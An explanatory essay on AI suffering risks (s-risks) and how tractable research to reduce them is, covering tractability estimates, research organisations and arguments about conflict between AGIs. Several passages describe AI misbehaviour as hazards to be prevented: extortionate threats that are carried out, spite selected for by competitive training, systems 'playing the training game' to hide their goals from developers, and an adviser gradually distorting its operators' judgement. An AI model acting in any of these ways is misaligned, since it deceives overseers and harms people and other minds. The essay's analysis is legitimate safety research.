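# Measuring tractability and progress in research to reduce suffering risks from AI

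## Suffering risks and the research that tries to reduce them

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on a scale vastly exceeding all suffering on Earth so far. The victims could be humans, other animals or, if computer programs can be conscious, digital minds. No such catastrophe has happened, so the few people who study s-risks reason from smaller precedents and from mechanisms that could cause one. Many focus on artificial intelligence (AI) because an advanced AI system could control more resources than any government has had and pursue the same goals for a very long time.

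Definitions of s-risks differ. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, uses David Althaus and Lukas Gloor's 2016 definition: events that bring about suffering "in cosmically significant amounts". "Significant" here means large relative to expected future suffering, counting only what intelligent life from Earth might influence. *S-risks*, written by Benjamin Hilton in 2022 for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, compares the suffering with that in Earth's past instead. Hilton notes that the choice of definition affects how likely an s-risk is. Under this definition, a future with many more individuals than the past may well qualify because it contains more suffering in total, even if most lives go well. People in the field often mean something narrower, an outcome so bad that it would be worse than human extinction.

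DiGiovanni offers factory farming as a precedent for a sudden, enormous increase in suffering, though hardly anyone involved wanted the animals to suffer. Meat producers have killed at least 10 billion land animals a year since 1970, and by 2020 they were killing about 70 billion a year.

### Agential, incidental and natural s-risks

The usual classification, which the s-risk researcher Tobias Baumann proposed in 2018, turns on the part that agents play in bringing the suffering about.

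In an agential s-risk, an intelligent being causes suffering on purpose. For example, two AI systems, A and B, might have different goals and each control a large share of the world's resources. A demands concessions and, because B's goals include preventing suffering, threatens to create vast numbers of suffering minds unless B gives way. B refuses, and A carries out the threat. Neither system values the suffering for its own sake, and both would have preferred a settlement. DiGiovanni compares such cases to wars and expects the causes of conflict between rational human parties to apply to AI systems too.

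Malevolence and retribution could also lead to this kind of outcome. A sadistic dictator with advanced technology and a secure hold on power could inflict suffering indefinitely, and so could a ruler who punishes rule-breakers far more than deterrence requires. DiGiovanni cites psychological research in which sadism, psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism tend to occur together, which suggests that people who enjoy cruelty may also be unusually manipulative and keen on power. An AI system might acquire similar traits in training. Spite, the most important of these for later sections, is an intrinsic motivation to frustrate other agents' preferences, at least under some conditions.

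An incidental s-risk is a side effect of an agent pursuing some other goal. Suppose a future civilisation runs many detailed simulations of the evolution of life to predict how other civilisations will behave before it meets them. If the simulations are faithful enough, the simulated animals may be sentient, and many generations of them will experience predation and disease. Removing the suffering would take effort and make the forecast less accurate, so the civilisation leaves it in. Another incidental s-risk is that digital minds doing the computational work of an interstellar economy might suffer. DiGiovanni considers this unlikely by default if designers can easily build such minds without the capacity to suffer, but nobody knows yet whether they can. If it is difficult, some designers may lack a strong enough incentive to try.

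In a natural s-risk, no agent causes the suffering. For example, animals on many planets might suffer much as wild animals do on Earth, while a spacefaring civilisation that could help them stays away because it is indifferent, has other priorities or prefers nature undisturbed. This scenario assumes that sentient life exists elsewhere, for which there is no evidence so far. If the civilisation had seeded those planets with wildlife itself, the suffering would count as incidental. AI plays a much smaller part in natural s-risks than in agential and incidental ones, and research on AI mostly leaves them aside.

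### How s-risks differ from extinction risks

Extinction prevents future lives, good or bad, whereas an s-risk requires that minds exist and suffer, so work that reduces one risk may not reduce the other. In *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, Ajantaival (2025) borrows a comparison of the future to a lottery with s-risks among the possible outcomes. In this analogy, merely avoiding extinction is like buying more tickets, while reducing s-risks raises the average value of the tickets already held.

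Human extinction and large-scale suffering can also happen together. An AI system that wiped out humanity might keep developing technology, and it could still cause suffering to animals or digital minds.

S-risk researchers and their critics differ less about likelihood than one might expect. 80,000 Hours guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction itself, which is part of its stated reason for concentrating on extinction. DiGiovanni, who favours work on s-risks, also thinks that the worst of them seem much less likely than extinction. Few agents have any reason to want more suffering, and there is no direct evidence of s-risks. How much weight a small probability deserves is partly an ethical question. Suffering-focused views give special priority to preventing intense suffering, while classical utilitarianism can rank improving the chance of a flourishing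 future above it. Fewer s-risks would be better on almost any view if nothing else changed, but that does not settle how much anyone should spend on reducing them.

### Some AI vocabulary

Much of the evidence in this field comes from experiments on language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of data to predict sequences, mainly of words. This training enables them to answer questions, write code or hold a conversation. Developers usually adjust a model after its main training. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to higher rewards. An AI agent is a system that takes actions in pursuit of a goal, often over many steps and with little supervision. It may consist of a language model with access to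 tools such as a web browser.

Out-of-distribution behaviour is what a system does in situations unlike those it trained on, and it can be surprising. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) gives an example from the London charity's work with other researchers: models fine-tuned on demonstrations of one narrow kind of misbehaviour can often become malicious much more generally. Such findings concern propensities, meaning what a system tends to do rather than what it can do.

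In this literature, alignment most often means making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend or value. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes the aim of alignment research more broadly, as developing techniques to ensure that AI systems do not cause harm. It adds that every such technique has failure modes, conditions under which there is a non-negligible chance that the technique will not provide safety. AI safety researchers have responded with defence in depth, which combines several protections so that if one fails, another can still work. This helps only to the extent that the protections do not all fail under the same conditions.

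### Worst-case AI safety

If alignment can fail, it makes sense to ask how bad the failure would be. Baumann (2018) built a research programme on that question in *An introduction to worst-case AI safety*, which defines worst-case AI safety as AI safety focused on reducing s-risks. He asked how to design powerful systems that reliably avoid s-risks, a narrower goal than alignment researchers' aim of designing systems that reliably pursue human values.

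He divided the demand into two parts. Advanced AI should not create large amounts of suffering as a means to some other end, and conflicts between AI systems, or between AI systems and humans, should not escalate to very bad outcomes. In conflicts, other agents should have no reason to create something terrible to extort the AI system, and the system itself should not make illegitimate threats or carry them out.

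The central idea of worst-case AI safety is that some bad outcomes can become less likely even if alignment fails. Baumann connects it with fail-safe AI, which covers measures that improve the result when the main approach to safety does not work. A successful fail-safe would lead to a "benign" failure, in which an AI system might have the wrong goals but there would not be vast amounts of suffering. The two concepts overlap but are not the same. For example, one proposal is to give an agent a surrogate goal, which threats would target in place of what the agent's principal cares about. Doing this in a fully aligned system would still count as worst-case AI safety, although nothing has failed. Baumann used the term only for technical measures. He excluded international cooperation against arms races, moral advocacy and AI policy, though he thought they might reduce s-risks just as well and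 was unsure which was more valuable.

An aligned AI system can still do harm if the people it obeys are malevolent or do not care about digital minds. DiGiovanni adds the risk of a near miss, in which training almost succeeds. Most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering, so a system with an arbitrary wrong goal would probably have no reason to increase it. But if developers train a system to attend to suffering and get the sign wrong, it might try to increase suffering. OpenAI had a harmless case of this error in 2019, when a bug led a language model to maximise the outputs that human raters had marked as bad. DiGiovanni concludes that solving alignment looks neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing s-risks from AI, and doubts that marginal alignment work reliably reduces them.

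Baumann presented the two efforts as complementary and expected few strong trade-offs between them, but he thought it would be a "striking coincidence" if alignment work were also the most effective way to reduce s-risks. A reader objected in the comments that general-purpose methods often serve many ends, just as one search engine handles unrelated queries. According to another comment, alignment methods could in principle serve any goal, including avoiding s-risks, but in practice people would align AI with human values or some economic purpose. The reader's objection has some force, because how far the two kinds of work overlap depends on which alignment methods succeed and what people use them for, and neither was known in 2018.

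### Who does the work

Baumann expected worst-case AI safety to stay neglected. He argued that companies have a commercial reason to want AI systems that do what users ask, but no comparable reason to pay for precautions against s-risks. The field has stayed small. Hilton's *S-risks* (2022) estimated that fewer than 50 people worldwide were working explicitly on s-risks. By comparison, 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control.

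The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is the organisation most directly concerned with s-risks from AI. It began in 2013 as a volunteer project and became an independent British charity at the end of 2021. According to its *About us* page, CLR currently focuses on harmful propensities in AI systems and on failures of cooperation between them. Its experimental researchers study how language models come to display malicious traits such as spitefulness and sadism. Its conceptual researchers work on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. CLR's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) says that "very limited capacity" has held back progress on the bargaining work.

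The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Team* page lists nine staff, six of them researchers, plus four research affiliates and eight summer fellows for 2026. The Charity Commission's *Center on Long-Term Risk* entry lists 17 employees and £2.36 million in spending for 2024. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *2025 Budget* (2025) comes to about £1.50 million, but it excludes restricted money in the charity's grant-making fund, so the difference from 2024 spending doesn't necessarily reflect a cut of that size.

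The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) is smaller and more philosophical. It publishes books and essays on suffering-focused ethics and on avoiding worst-case outcomes, and runs an introductory fellowship for new researchers. Individual donors supply all its money. Its *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025) sought $200,000, enough to support the equivalent of three full-time team members.

The Cooperative AI Foundation mainly makes grants, and reducing s-risks is not its stated purpose. Its field, cooperative AI, is the study of how AI systems with different goals or principals can reach outcomes that are good for all of them. This is relevant to s-risks because conflict between AI systems is one of the main agential scenarios. Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) lists a grant of $500,000 for a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University that studies the foundations of cooperative AI. The foundation had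 six employees in 2024, and the Charity Commission's *Financial history Cooperative AI Foundation* page shows that it spent £1.73 million that year, including about £750,000 in grants to institutions. People also move between these organisations. For example, Jesse Clifton stepped down as executive director of CLR in January 2025 and became a trustee of the foundation that June, according to Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024).

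CLR and the foundation together spent about £4.1 million in 2024. Only part of that was for s-risk research in the strict sense.

### Three objections

Donors have to decide whether even this modest sum is well spent, and other AI safety researchers have to decide whether the work deserves time that could go to alignment. They raise three objections.

- **Too speculative:** the causal stories run through technologies and agents that do not exist yet, so nobody can tell whether an intervention would help, do nothing or make matters worse.
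- **Too far from real systems:** results from theory, or from today's language models, may not hold for the far more capable systems that could cause an s-risk.
- **Unmeasurable:** nobody can observe whether an unprecedented catastrophe in the distant future has become slightly less likely.

People in the field share these worries. Ajantaival calls s-risk reduction a "nebulous" goal with poorly defined next steps, and the Center on Long-Term Risk studies whether its own interventions could increase s-risks. The Cooperative AI Foundation wrote in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* (2025) that work like its own typically takes years to show measurable results, and that for now it could report mostly on activities.

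## What tractability means and how it can be estimated

All three objections bear on tractability, the share of a problem that a given proportional increase in resources would solve. Donors use tractability in a formula for comparing very different problems. According to EA Forum's *ITN framework*, a reference page on a discussion site about doing the most good with limited resources, Holden Karnofsky developed the framework around 2013 to guide grantmaking, and Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out a quantitative version in late 2014. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* uses the quantitative version, which splits the good done by an extra pound or person into three factors.

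| Factor | Question | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Importance (scale) | How much good would it do to solve the problem? | good done ÷ % of problem solved |
| Tractability (solvability) | What share of the problem would a doubling of resources solve? | % of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources |
| Neglectedness | How much does an extra pound add to what people already spend? | % increase in resources ÷ extra £ |

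Multiplying the three factors cancels the percentages and leaves the good done per extra pound. For example, £40,000 is a 1% increase for a field that spends £4 million a year, which is roughly what the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Cooperative AI Foundation together spent in 2024. For a field that spends £400 million a year, it is a 0.01% increase. If the two problems were equally important and equally tractable, the money would do a hundred times as much good in the smaller field.

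Tractability concerns what the next unit of effort would achieve. Let R be the resources already committed to a problem, u(R) the good they achieve, and U the good that a complete solution would do. Tractability is then R × u′(R) ÷ U, where u′(R) is the extra good from one more unit of resources. This does not depend on whether anyone can ever solve the problem completely. Nobody will abolish war, but a treaty that prevents some wars still solves part of the problem. Conversely, a solvable problem can have low tractability when little has been spent on it. A commenter on Kwa's *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022) points out that going from $1 million to $2 million of spending on a COVID vaccine would not have given an appreciable chance of success, whereas going from $100 billion to $200 billion would have. The early doubling would have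 achieved little unless it attracted more money.

S-risk researchers can count any percentage reduction in expected suffering as progress, without having to define what it would mean to "solve" s-risks. But the percentage depends on how broadly they define the problem. Removing a tenth of the spiteful behaviour in language models might remove a thousandth of the s-risk from AI. The narrower problem looks more tractable but is correspondingly less important, so the value of the work is the same under either definition.

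*Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* suggests, as rough benchmarks, that doubling the resources spent on a problem might remove 10% to 100% of the damage where progress is easy and 1% where it is slow. Kwa argues that most problems fall within about this range, taking 10% per doubling as his baseline. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, to be a tenth solved, and he thinks most problems that are solvable in theory do at least that well. A problem ten times more tractable would be completely solved after one doubling, which is rare.

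The argument assumes logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of resources solves about the same share of the problem. Kwa notes that this can fail if returns follow another curve, if a solution is impossible in theory, or if nobody has a plan of attack, as with teleportation. If s-risk research has a plan of attack, its tractability is probably not thousands of times lower than that of ordinary problems, and the small size of the field counts strongly in its favour. If it has no plan, being neglected does not count in its favour. Another commenter suspects that very neglected problems often have some hidden barrier, and reports finding no organisation to fund when looking into adaptation to extreme heat. S-risk research does have organisations to fund, but doubling the research staff of the Center on Long-Term Risk would mean finding only six more people with rare skills, and a smooth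 curve is at best a crude approximation for numbers this small.

### When work on AI conflict could matter

A plan of attack needs a problem that would not go away by itself. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, examine this for conflict between AGIs. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI system with broadly human capabilities. They set aside policy and consider only technical work, such as choosing training environments that do not favour spite. Such work can make a difference only if two conditions hold:

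- **AGIs will not always avoid conflict, even though it is materially costly.** Either at least one of them does not regard the conflict as a cost, or systems that are able to start a war may still be unable to avoid one.
- **Intent alignment does not make the work redundant.** Intent alignment means that AI systems try to do what their overseers want. Either aligned systems can still end up in conflicts that their overseers would reject on reflection, or designers can make conflict less likely even in systems that are not aligned.

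The restriction to conflicts that overseers would reject is deliberate. If the people in charge want a war, the problem is their motives, and better AI design will not fix that.

Wars between capable agents are puzzling because there is usually a settlement that both sides would have preferred. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, a companion essay by Clifton, adapts political scientists' explanations for human wars. An agent may not know how strong or determined its rival is and may gamble that the rival will give way. A rising power may be unable to promise credibly that it won't exploit its future strength, so a rival attacks while it still can. Or both sides may commit in advance to accepting only certain settlements and then discover that their demands are incompatible.

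AGIs might be much better than governments at solving the first two problems. They could let a rival inspect copies of themselves, or jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out a treaty. Clifton gives several reasons to doubt that this will always happen. Early on, an AI system that stops to make itself transparent could fall behind its competitors. The ability to start a destructive conflict might arrive before the ability to inspect another system. In very complex systems, willingness to fight may depend on so many factors that no one can easily verify it. Even perfect inspection does not prevent incompatible commitments, because agents sometimes have to commit before they know what others have committed to.

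*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies similar reasoning to conflict between AI and humans. It argues that failures of information and commitment are especially likely there, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure and AI systems are hard to interpret. Some of this reasoning also applies to conflict between AI systems, though they might be able to interpret one another better than people can interpret them.

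So there are reasonable grounds for the first condition, which needs only that costly conflict sometimes happens. The arguments do not show how often.

### The alignment dilemma

A sceptic can accept all this and still think that work on conflict is a poor use of money. The argument runs as follows:

1. Any AGI that could start a catastrophic conflict is either aligned with its operators or misaligned.
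2. An aligned AGI would avoid needless conflict unaided. It would consult its operators before doing anything irreversible, and it could work out how to bargain far faster than today's researchers.
3. A misaligned AGI is beyond influence. Designers who failed to give it the goals they wanted cannot expect to control how it behaves in a conflict.
4. Work aimed specifically at conflict is therefore either unnecessary or futile.

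Clifton and colleagues reject the second and third premises.

Against the second, they argue that alignment concerns what a system is trying to do, and a system can try to serve its operators and still fail. This happens when the system lacks a skill that cooperation requires, or misunderstands what its operators want in a conflict, and consultation does not catch the error. For instance, developers in a hurry might settle on an architecture that cannot make credible commitments. An AI adviser might gradually and unintentionally distort its operators' judgement, so that they approve a strategy they would once have rejected. Or a catastrophe might leave no operator able to step in. In each case, later and wiser deliberation cannot reverse an early decision.

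This reply supports a smaller research programme than it may seem to, because if aligned assistants will soon be able to study bargaining, people can leave most open questions in bargaining theory to them. Clifton and colleagues accept this and recommend giving lower priority to questions that people can defer. The remaining work has to be finished before the assistants arrive or while people are learning to use them. One proposal is a manual advising overseers which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage in an AI system and which to prevent for a time. The manual would help only if early commitments are hard to undo, and the argument that they are relies on scenarios, since no AGI has yet made such a commitment.

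Their reply to the third premise also depends on timing. They worry that a misaligned AI system may at some point start "playing the training game", behaving well in training because it understands the process and not because it shares its developers' aims. After that, rewards may no longer change its goals. But it will have acquired those goals earlier, when developers might be able to influence their general character without choosing them precisely.

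Suppose an agent can choose between two actions. With the first, it and its rival both score 10. With the second, it scores 8 and its rival scores 5. A developer who rewards the agent's own score favours the first action, but one who keeps whichever agent finishes further ahead favours the second, because a lead of 3 beats a tie. Over many rounds, the competitive procedure selects for agents that give up some of their own score to harm others. A developer can foresee this pressure towards spite, and remove it by dropping the competitive procedure, without knowing whether the agents will end up caring about money, approval or something else.

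Clifton and colleagues compare this to human evolution. An observer might not have predicted what people would come to value, but could have predicted from the structure of the competition that they would sometimes want to help or harm one another.

This makes the third premise look too strong, although the reply also has gaps. The pressure has to produce a general disposition to harm others, not just a habit tied to one opponent in one environment. According to the paper, a general disposition is more likely if a system trains in several environments that reward spite, because "infer what the other agent wants and prevent it" is a simpler rule than a separate habit for each. The disposition also has to survive later training, and developers have to be willing to give up the competitive procedure, which they may not be if it produces more capable agents. Experiments on today's models can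 provide evidence on whether the disposition is general and whether it survives later training.

The first premise is also somewhat doubtful. Alignment may come in degrees, and an aligned system may have to bargain with an unaligned one. The aligned system's good goals would not guarantee peace between them, so work on how it responds to threats could still be useful.

The dilemma therefore does not prove that the work is pointless, but it does narrow the field's options. Bargaining research is easiest to justify when people cannot defer it, and research on dispositions when a crude change early in training would have lasting effects.

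### Multiplying rough probabilities

Clifton and colleagues expect people to disagree less about whether such work could help at all than about how likely and how large the conflicts are, how much depends on alignment, and how well particular interventions work. Multiplying rough guesses at these quantities at least makes the disagreements explicit. The following estimate is illustrative, and nobody has measured any of the numbers in it.

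Suppose a research programme addresses one threat model, in which competitive training produces spiteful AGIs that later carry out terrible threats.

| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| The threat model is real: AI development would take this path unless something stopped it | 0.05 |
| Ordinary alignment work and other precautions would not fix the problem by default | 0.3 |
| Developers adopt the programme's results | 0.1 |
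| Share of the remaining risk that the results remove once adopted | 0.1 |

The product is 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00015, so the programme lowers the probability of the catastrophe by about 1 in 6,700. Without the programme, the probability would be 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015, so this is a 1% reduction in the risk. If the programme also doubled the resources devoted to this threat model, its tractability would match the 80,000 Hours benchmark for slow progress.

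Each value has to be estimated on the assumption that the earlier conditions hold. For instance, if spiteful AGIs are a real danger, developers may see warning signs, which would make them more likely to adopt a remedy than they seem today.

Suppose each factor may be three times too high or too low. Four such errors in the same direction change the result by a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81. The estimate would range from about 0.000002 to 0.012, and the top of the range is more than 6,000 times the bottom. If the errors were independent, some would probably cancel out. A typical overall error would be nearer a factor of 9, giving a range from about 0.00002 to 0.0014. But the errors may well be correlated. Someone who overrates the threat model because they have studied it for years may also overrate their own remedy.

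A range this wide can still settle some choices. If the same money could instead lower the probability of human extinction by 0.001, then on the central estimate the s-risk programme would be the better choice only for donors who consider the catastrophe at least 7 times as bad as extinction. This threshold is about 540 times at the bottom of the range and about a twelfth at the top. A donor who thinks the s-risk is thousands of times worse than extinction can therefore choose the programme without refining the estimate, while one who thinks it is 20 times worse needs better evidence or some other basis for deciding.

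The calculation also shows where people disagree. Someone who accepts the dilemma's second premise will put the second factor far below 0.3, and someone who accepts the third premise will put the last factor close to zero. Because the factors are multiplied, if developers are unlikely to adopt a programme's remedy, doubling the chance of adoption helps as much as making the remedy twice as effective.

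The product leaves out the possibility that an intervention makes matters worse and the value of anything learned along the way. It is also a poor tool for ranking two s-risk programmes when the high end of each programme's range is thousands of times the low end.

### What experts say about tractability

One can also ask specialists instead of estimating every step oneself. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 sub-areas and, between December 2024 and March 2025, asked researchers to rate them. They invited 515 people, mainly researchers with relevant publications, and 53 rated at least one sub-area.

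Respondents chose the categories they knew about and rated their agreement with two statements about each sub-area from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The importance statement was that solving the sub-area's core challenges would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic impact. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable advances. Each sub-area's "promise" score was the product of its two average ratings, with a maximum of 25. The survey excluded 29 sub-areas with too few ratings, leaving 76.

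Research on how new capabilities emerge as models grow had the highest promise score, 21.25, though only three people rated its importance and four its tractability. Work on interactions between several AI agents also scored well.

| Multi-agent sub-area | Rank | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metrics and evaluations | 7 | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) | 18.35 |
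| Security | 8 | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) | 18.29 |
| Safety and emergent functionality | 11 | 4.57 (7) | 3.86 (7) | 17.63 |
| Collusion and emergent collective behaviour | 17 | 4.43 (7) | 3.80 (5) | 16.83 |
| Network effects and destabilising dynamics | 18 | 4.33 (6) | 3.83 (6) | 16.61 |

The ratings suggest that specialists see useful work to do on multi-agent problems. This is some evidence against the claim that nobody has a plan of attack, at least for the empirical side of cooperative AI. On the theoretical side, decision theory and rational agency, which overlaps with research on bargaining, ranked lower, at 53rd.

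The exact ranks are not very reliable. Multi-agent security would have fallen from 8th to 14th if one of the seven people who rated its importance had scored it two points lower. People also rated the fields they had chosen to work in, which may have made them optimistic. O'Brien and colleagues call the results directional.

A larger difficulty for s-risks is that the survey measured different quantities. A harm that kills 100 people is far below the scale of an s-risk, and research that prevents such harms may do nothing to reduce s-risks. The survey also used "measurable advances" in a sub-area rather than the percentage of risk removed, and a fixed sum where the formula uses a proportional increase. Ten million dollars over two years would roughly double the combined spending of the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Cooperative AI Foundation, but it would be a small addition to a large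 field such as cybersecurity. Finally, if tractability varies by a factor of 100, as Kwa suggests, the survey's 1-to-5 scale cannot represent that range, because its ratings differ by a factor of five at most.

In a survey more useful to the field, respondents would estimate how much doubling resources would reduce the risk from a particular s-risk threat model. Very few people would probably be qualified to respond, and many of them would work for the organisations that stood to receive the extra funding.

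### Why planning is hard, and when it might get easier

Lukas Gloor, who used to work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, traces part of the difficulty to how the field began. Researchers who want to do good usually start from a problem they can see, try to understand it and then look for a remedy. He and his colleagues instead chose a class of outcomes that would be overwhelmingly bad by their values, without considering tractability, and then looked for ways those outcomes might happen. This method also invites bias, because people who search for the worst scenarios are likely to pick ones whose probability or severity they have overestimated, and then to notice the evidence that supports them.

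Gloor adds that s-risk researchers have to look a step further ahead than most people working on AI. They have to predict how people will build transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake society, and also what the world will be like afterwards and which present actions will still matter then. He concedes that forecasting research offers only the "brittlest" reasons to think anyone can do this.

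He responds by proposing interventions that require less prediction. Agents keep pursuing their objectives in many different environments, so whoever shapes the objectives of the first powerful AI systems may influence the distant future without forecasting it in detail. He suggests preventing malevolent motivations in those systems. He also suggests choosing designs very different from any that could produce outcomes worse than extinction, so that a small error cannot turn one into the other.

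This requires knowing how the systems work. Gloor thought it might be too early for that when he wrote, when the Center on Long-Term Risk had only recently begun to study language models. He compares this with early alignment research, which struggled to be useful before it became clear that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, could lead fairly directly to human-level AI. He thinks reducing s-risks from AI will become tractable enough for people with the right skills once they know more about what transformative AI will look like, if it isn't already. He expects alignment researchers to be the first to notice.

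The claim is plausible but would be hard to prove wrong as stated. Gloor does not say when the moment will come or how to recognise it, and he allows that s-risks might stay intractable even for the best-placed researchers. A reasonable test would be whether researchers can name a specific training choice, predict how it will change a dangerous disposition, and then find the predicted change in models that resemble those they worry about.

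Gloor's advice to watch for the right moment also has to be reconciled with the replies to the dilemma, which depend on acting early. Researchers learn more about the relevant systems as those systems get closer, but they may have less chance to influence them once developers have settled on training methods or AI systems have made irreversible commitments. If both points are right, tractability rises for a while and then falls, possibly quite fast.

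## The objection that the work is too speculative

Critics who call research on s-risks speculative doubt that anyone can know it does any good. They may have at least three different complaints in mind. They may think that s-risks are too unlikely to deserve attention, that nobody can estimate how likely they are, or that nobody can tell whether a given project makes them more or less likely. A reply to one complaint often doesn't answer the others.

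### Very unlikely catastrophes

Spelled out, the argument from low probability that 80,000 Hours uses to put extinction first runs:

1. An s-risk needs an unusual motive, a disastrous conflict or an enormous side effect, and an agent powerful enough to act on a vast scale.
2. That combination is much less likely than human extinction.
3. People who cannot work on everything should work on the likelier catastrophe.

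S-risk researchers mainly dispute the last step. In *Sadism and s-risks from first principles*, Buhler (2025) grants that it seems very unlikely by default that any agent would create astronomical suffering out of sadism, but the essay is still about how to prevent this.

One reply is that there are several routes to an s-risk. Four independent routes, each with a 1% chance, would give about a 3.9% chance of at least one happening. The chance would be only 1% if they always happened together. The real routes fall somewhere in between, because most of them depend on AI powerful enough to act on a vast scale.

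Another reply is that probability must be weighed against stakes. Most houses never burn down, but people still insure them and cities pay for fire brigades. By the same reasoning, a catastrophe that is a tenth as likely as extinction but would be ten times as bad deserves as much effort, if it is equally easy to prevent.

Expected-value reasoning goes wrong if people apply it without limit. Suppose one project will certainly save 1,000 lives, and another has a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing a catastrophe as bad as a billion billion deaths. In expectation the second project saves a million lives, so it wins by a factor of a thousand. Anyone could then make a third project win by describing a still larger catastrophe. Some philosophers would therefore ignore sufficiently small probabilities. *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) cites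 a 2019 article by Bradley Monton for this view.

A rule that ignores probabilities below some cut-off depends on how finely risks are divided, because a 1% risk can be split into a million more specific scenarios, each of which might fall below the cut-off. It also matters whether the rule applies to the probability of the catastrophe or to the amount by which the research lowers it. In the made-up estimate of the last section, the catastrophe had a 1.5% chance without the research programme, and the programme lowered it by 1 in 6,700. A cut-off that excludes the programme because its effect is so small would also exclude voting in most national elections. The objection is much stronger if the catastrophe itself has a one-in-a-trillion chance. Nobody has shown that s-risks are that unlikely or measured their probability, and researchers don't have records of past cases to estimate it from,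 as insurers do for fires.

### Probabilities that nobody can measure

David Manheim (2025), in *...but is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, presses this point. He is writing about improving the long-term future in general, but most of what he says applies to s-risks:

1. If humanity survives, the possible futures are open-ended, and people have explored very few of them.
2. Societies, technologies and moral views interact in such complicated ways that nobody can forecast them over centuries.
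3. History offers little evidence about how to steer a civilisation for thousands of years.
4. So nobody is likely to know the relative probabilities of these futures, and many interventions would help in some of them and do harm in others.
5. Preventing extinction is more tractable, because its likely causes are well known and fields such as biosecurity offer clear places to intervene.

Several people disagreed in the comments. Tyler John argued that the future might become more predictable if people built powerful AI agents with stable, well-understood goals, since those goals would determine much of what happened. Derek Shiller made the point more generally, arguing that the goals of past institutions drifted because people vary and unexpected events intervene, but that technology may make institutions better at preserving themselves. Manheim answered that building such agents is the purpose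 of alignment research, so this is an argument for alignment.

Nuño Sempere questioned the contrast with extinction. He quoted the abstract of the paper that Manheim had cited for the known causes of extinction. According to the abstract, human extinction would require events that have been very improbable historically or have never happened, which creates "deep uncertainty". Manheim thought Sempere had misread it. Sempere's point seems right at least for AI, because there is no record of past AI takeovers from which to calculate a rate.

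A probability can be unknown without being negligible. Someone who cannot choose between 0.1% and 5% still has reason to take precautions that would be worthwhile at 0.1%, as long as those precautions reduce the risk rather than increase it. Manheim denies that anyone can count on this in his fourth step, which is the most serious part of his argument.

### Not knowing whether the work helps or harms

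Suppose an intervention lowers the probability of an s-risk by x with probability p, and raises it by x otherwise. The expected gain is px − (1 − p)x, or (2p − 1)x. With p = 0.55, the expected gain is a tenth of x, which would shrink the 1-in-6,700 effect from the last section to about 1 in 67,000. But someone who can say only that p lies between 0.45 and 0.60 can say only that the expected gain lies between −0.1x and +0.2x, and so cannot recommend the intervention even if it is free.

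Knowing the relative size of the benefit and the harm would help determine whether the intervention is favourable. If the harm would be half as large as the benefit, the intervention breaks even at p = 1/3, so it is favourable across the whole range of p from 0.45 to 0.60. If the harm would be twice as large, it breaks even at p = 2/3 and is unfavourable across that range. Pointing to the stakes doesn't help, because a worse catastrophe increases both the possible expected gain and the possible expected loss.

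Luke Muehlhauser, of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, reported a similar problem in practice. He wrote that whenever he investigated the long-term effects of an AI-related intervention, he found it "nearly as likely to be net-negative as net-positive". He ended up funding mostly work that builds knowledge and trains people. Michael St Jules (2021) quotes his comment in *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks more than it increases them?*

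Separating two questions helps to find where an intervention might go wrong. DiGiovanni does this in *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness*, using a framework he credits to Anni Leskelä. An intervention is robust to the extent that the case for it does not depend on factors that are unusually hard to estimate, including undiscovered ones.

- **Outcome robustness** means that changing some broadly described target variable in a given direction would be good on balance.
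- **Implementation robustness** means that the intervention would (i) change the target variable in the intended direction and (ii) avoid changing other variables in ways that might outweigh the intended benefit.

DiGiovanni warns that people often check one and forget the other, or check only part (i) of implementation robustness. Part (ii) is slightly stricter than it needs to be, because side effects are acceptable if there is good reason to think that they are also beneficial or that the intended benefit outweighs them.

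### Three ways to backfire

#### Near misses

Alignment work could increase s-risks if it turned complete failures into near misses, in which an almost aligned system does more harm than an indifferent one. In the comments on St Jules's post, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes compares this to throwing darts. The bullseye is an AI system that does what people want. Some other parts of the board have terrible scores, while missing the board scores zero, so a player who would otherwise miss it might do worse with better aim.

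Byrnes doubts that AI developers would miss their intended goals entirely without alignment researchers. All of them want their systems to do as they intend, and he expects obvious techniques to get them roughly there. Alignment research would then bring the systems closer to what developers intend. He allows that this depends on the design, and that some training methods might still produce systems with arbitrary goals. St Jules isn't convinced that closer alignment reduces the risk of suffering, even for systems that are already roughly aligned. A system that shares more human values may create more sentient beings, or get into more conflicts with others.

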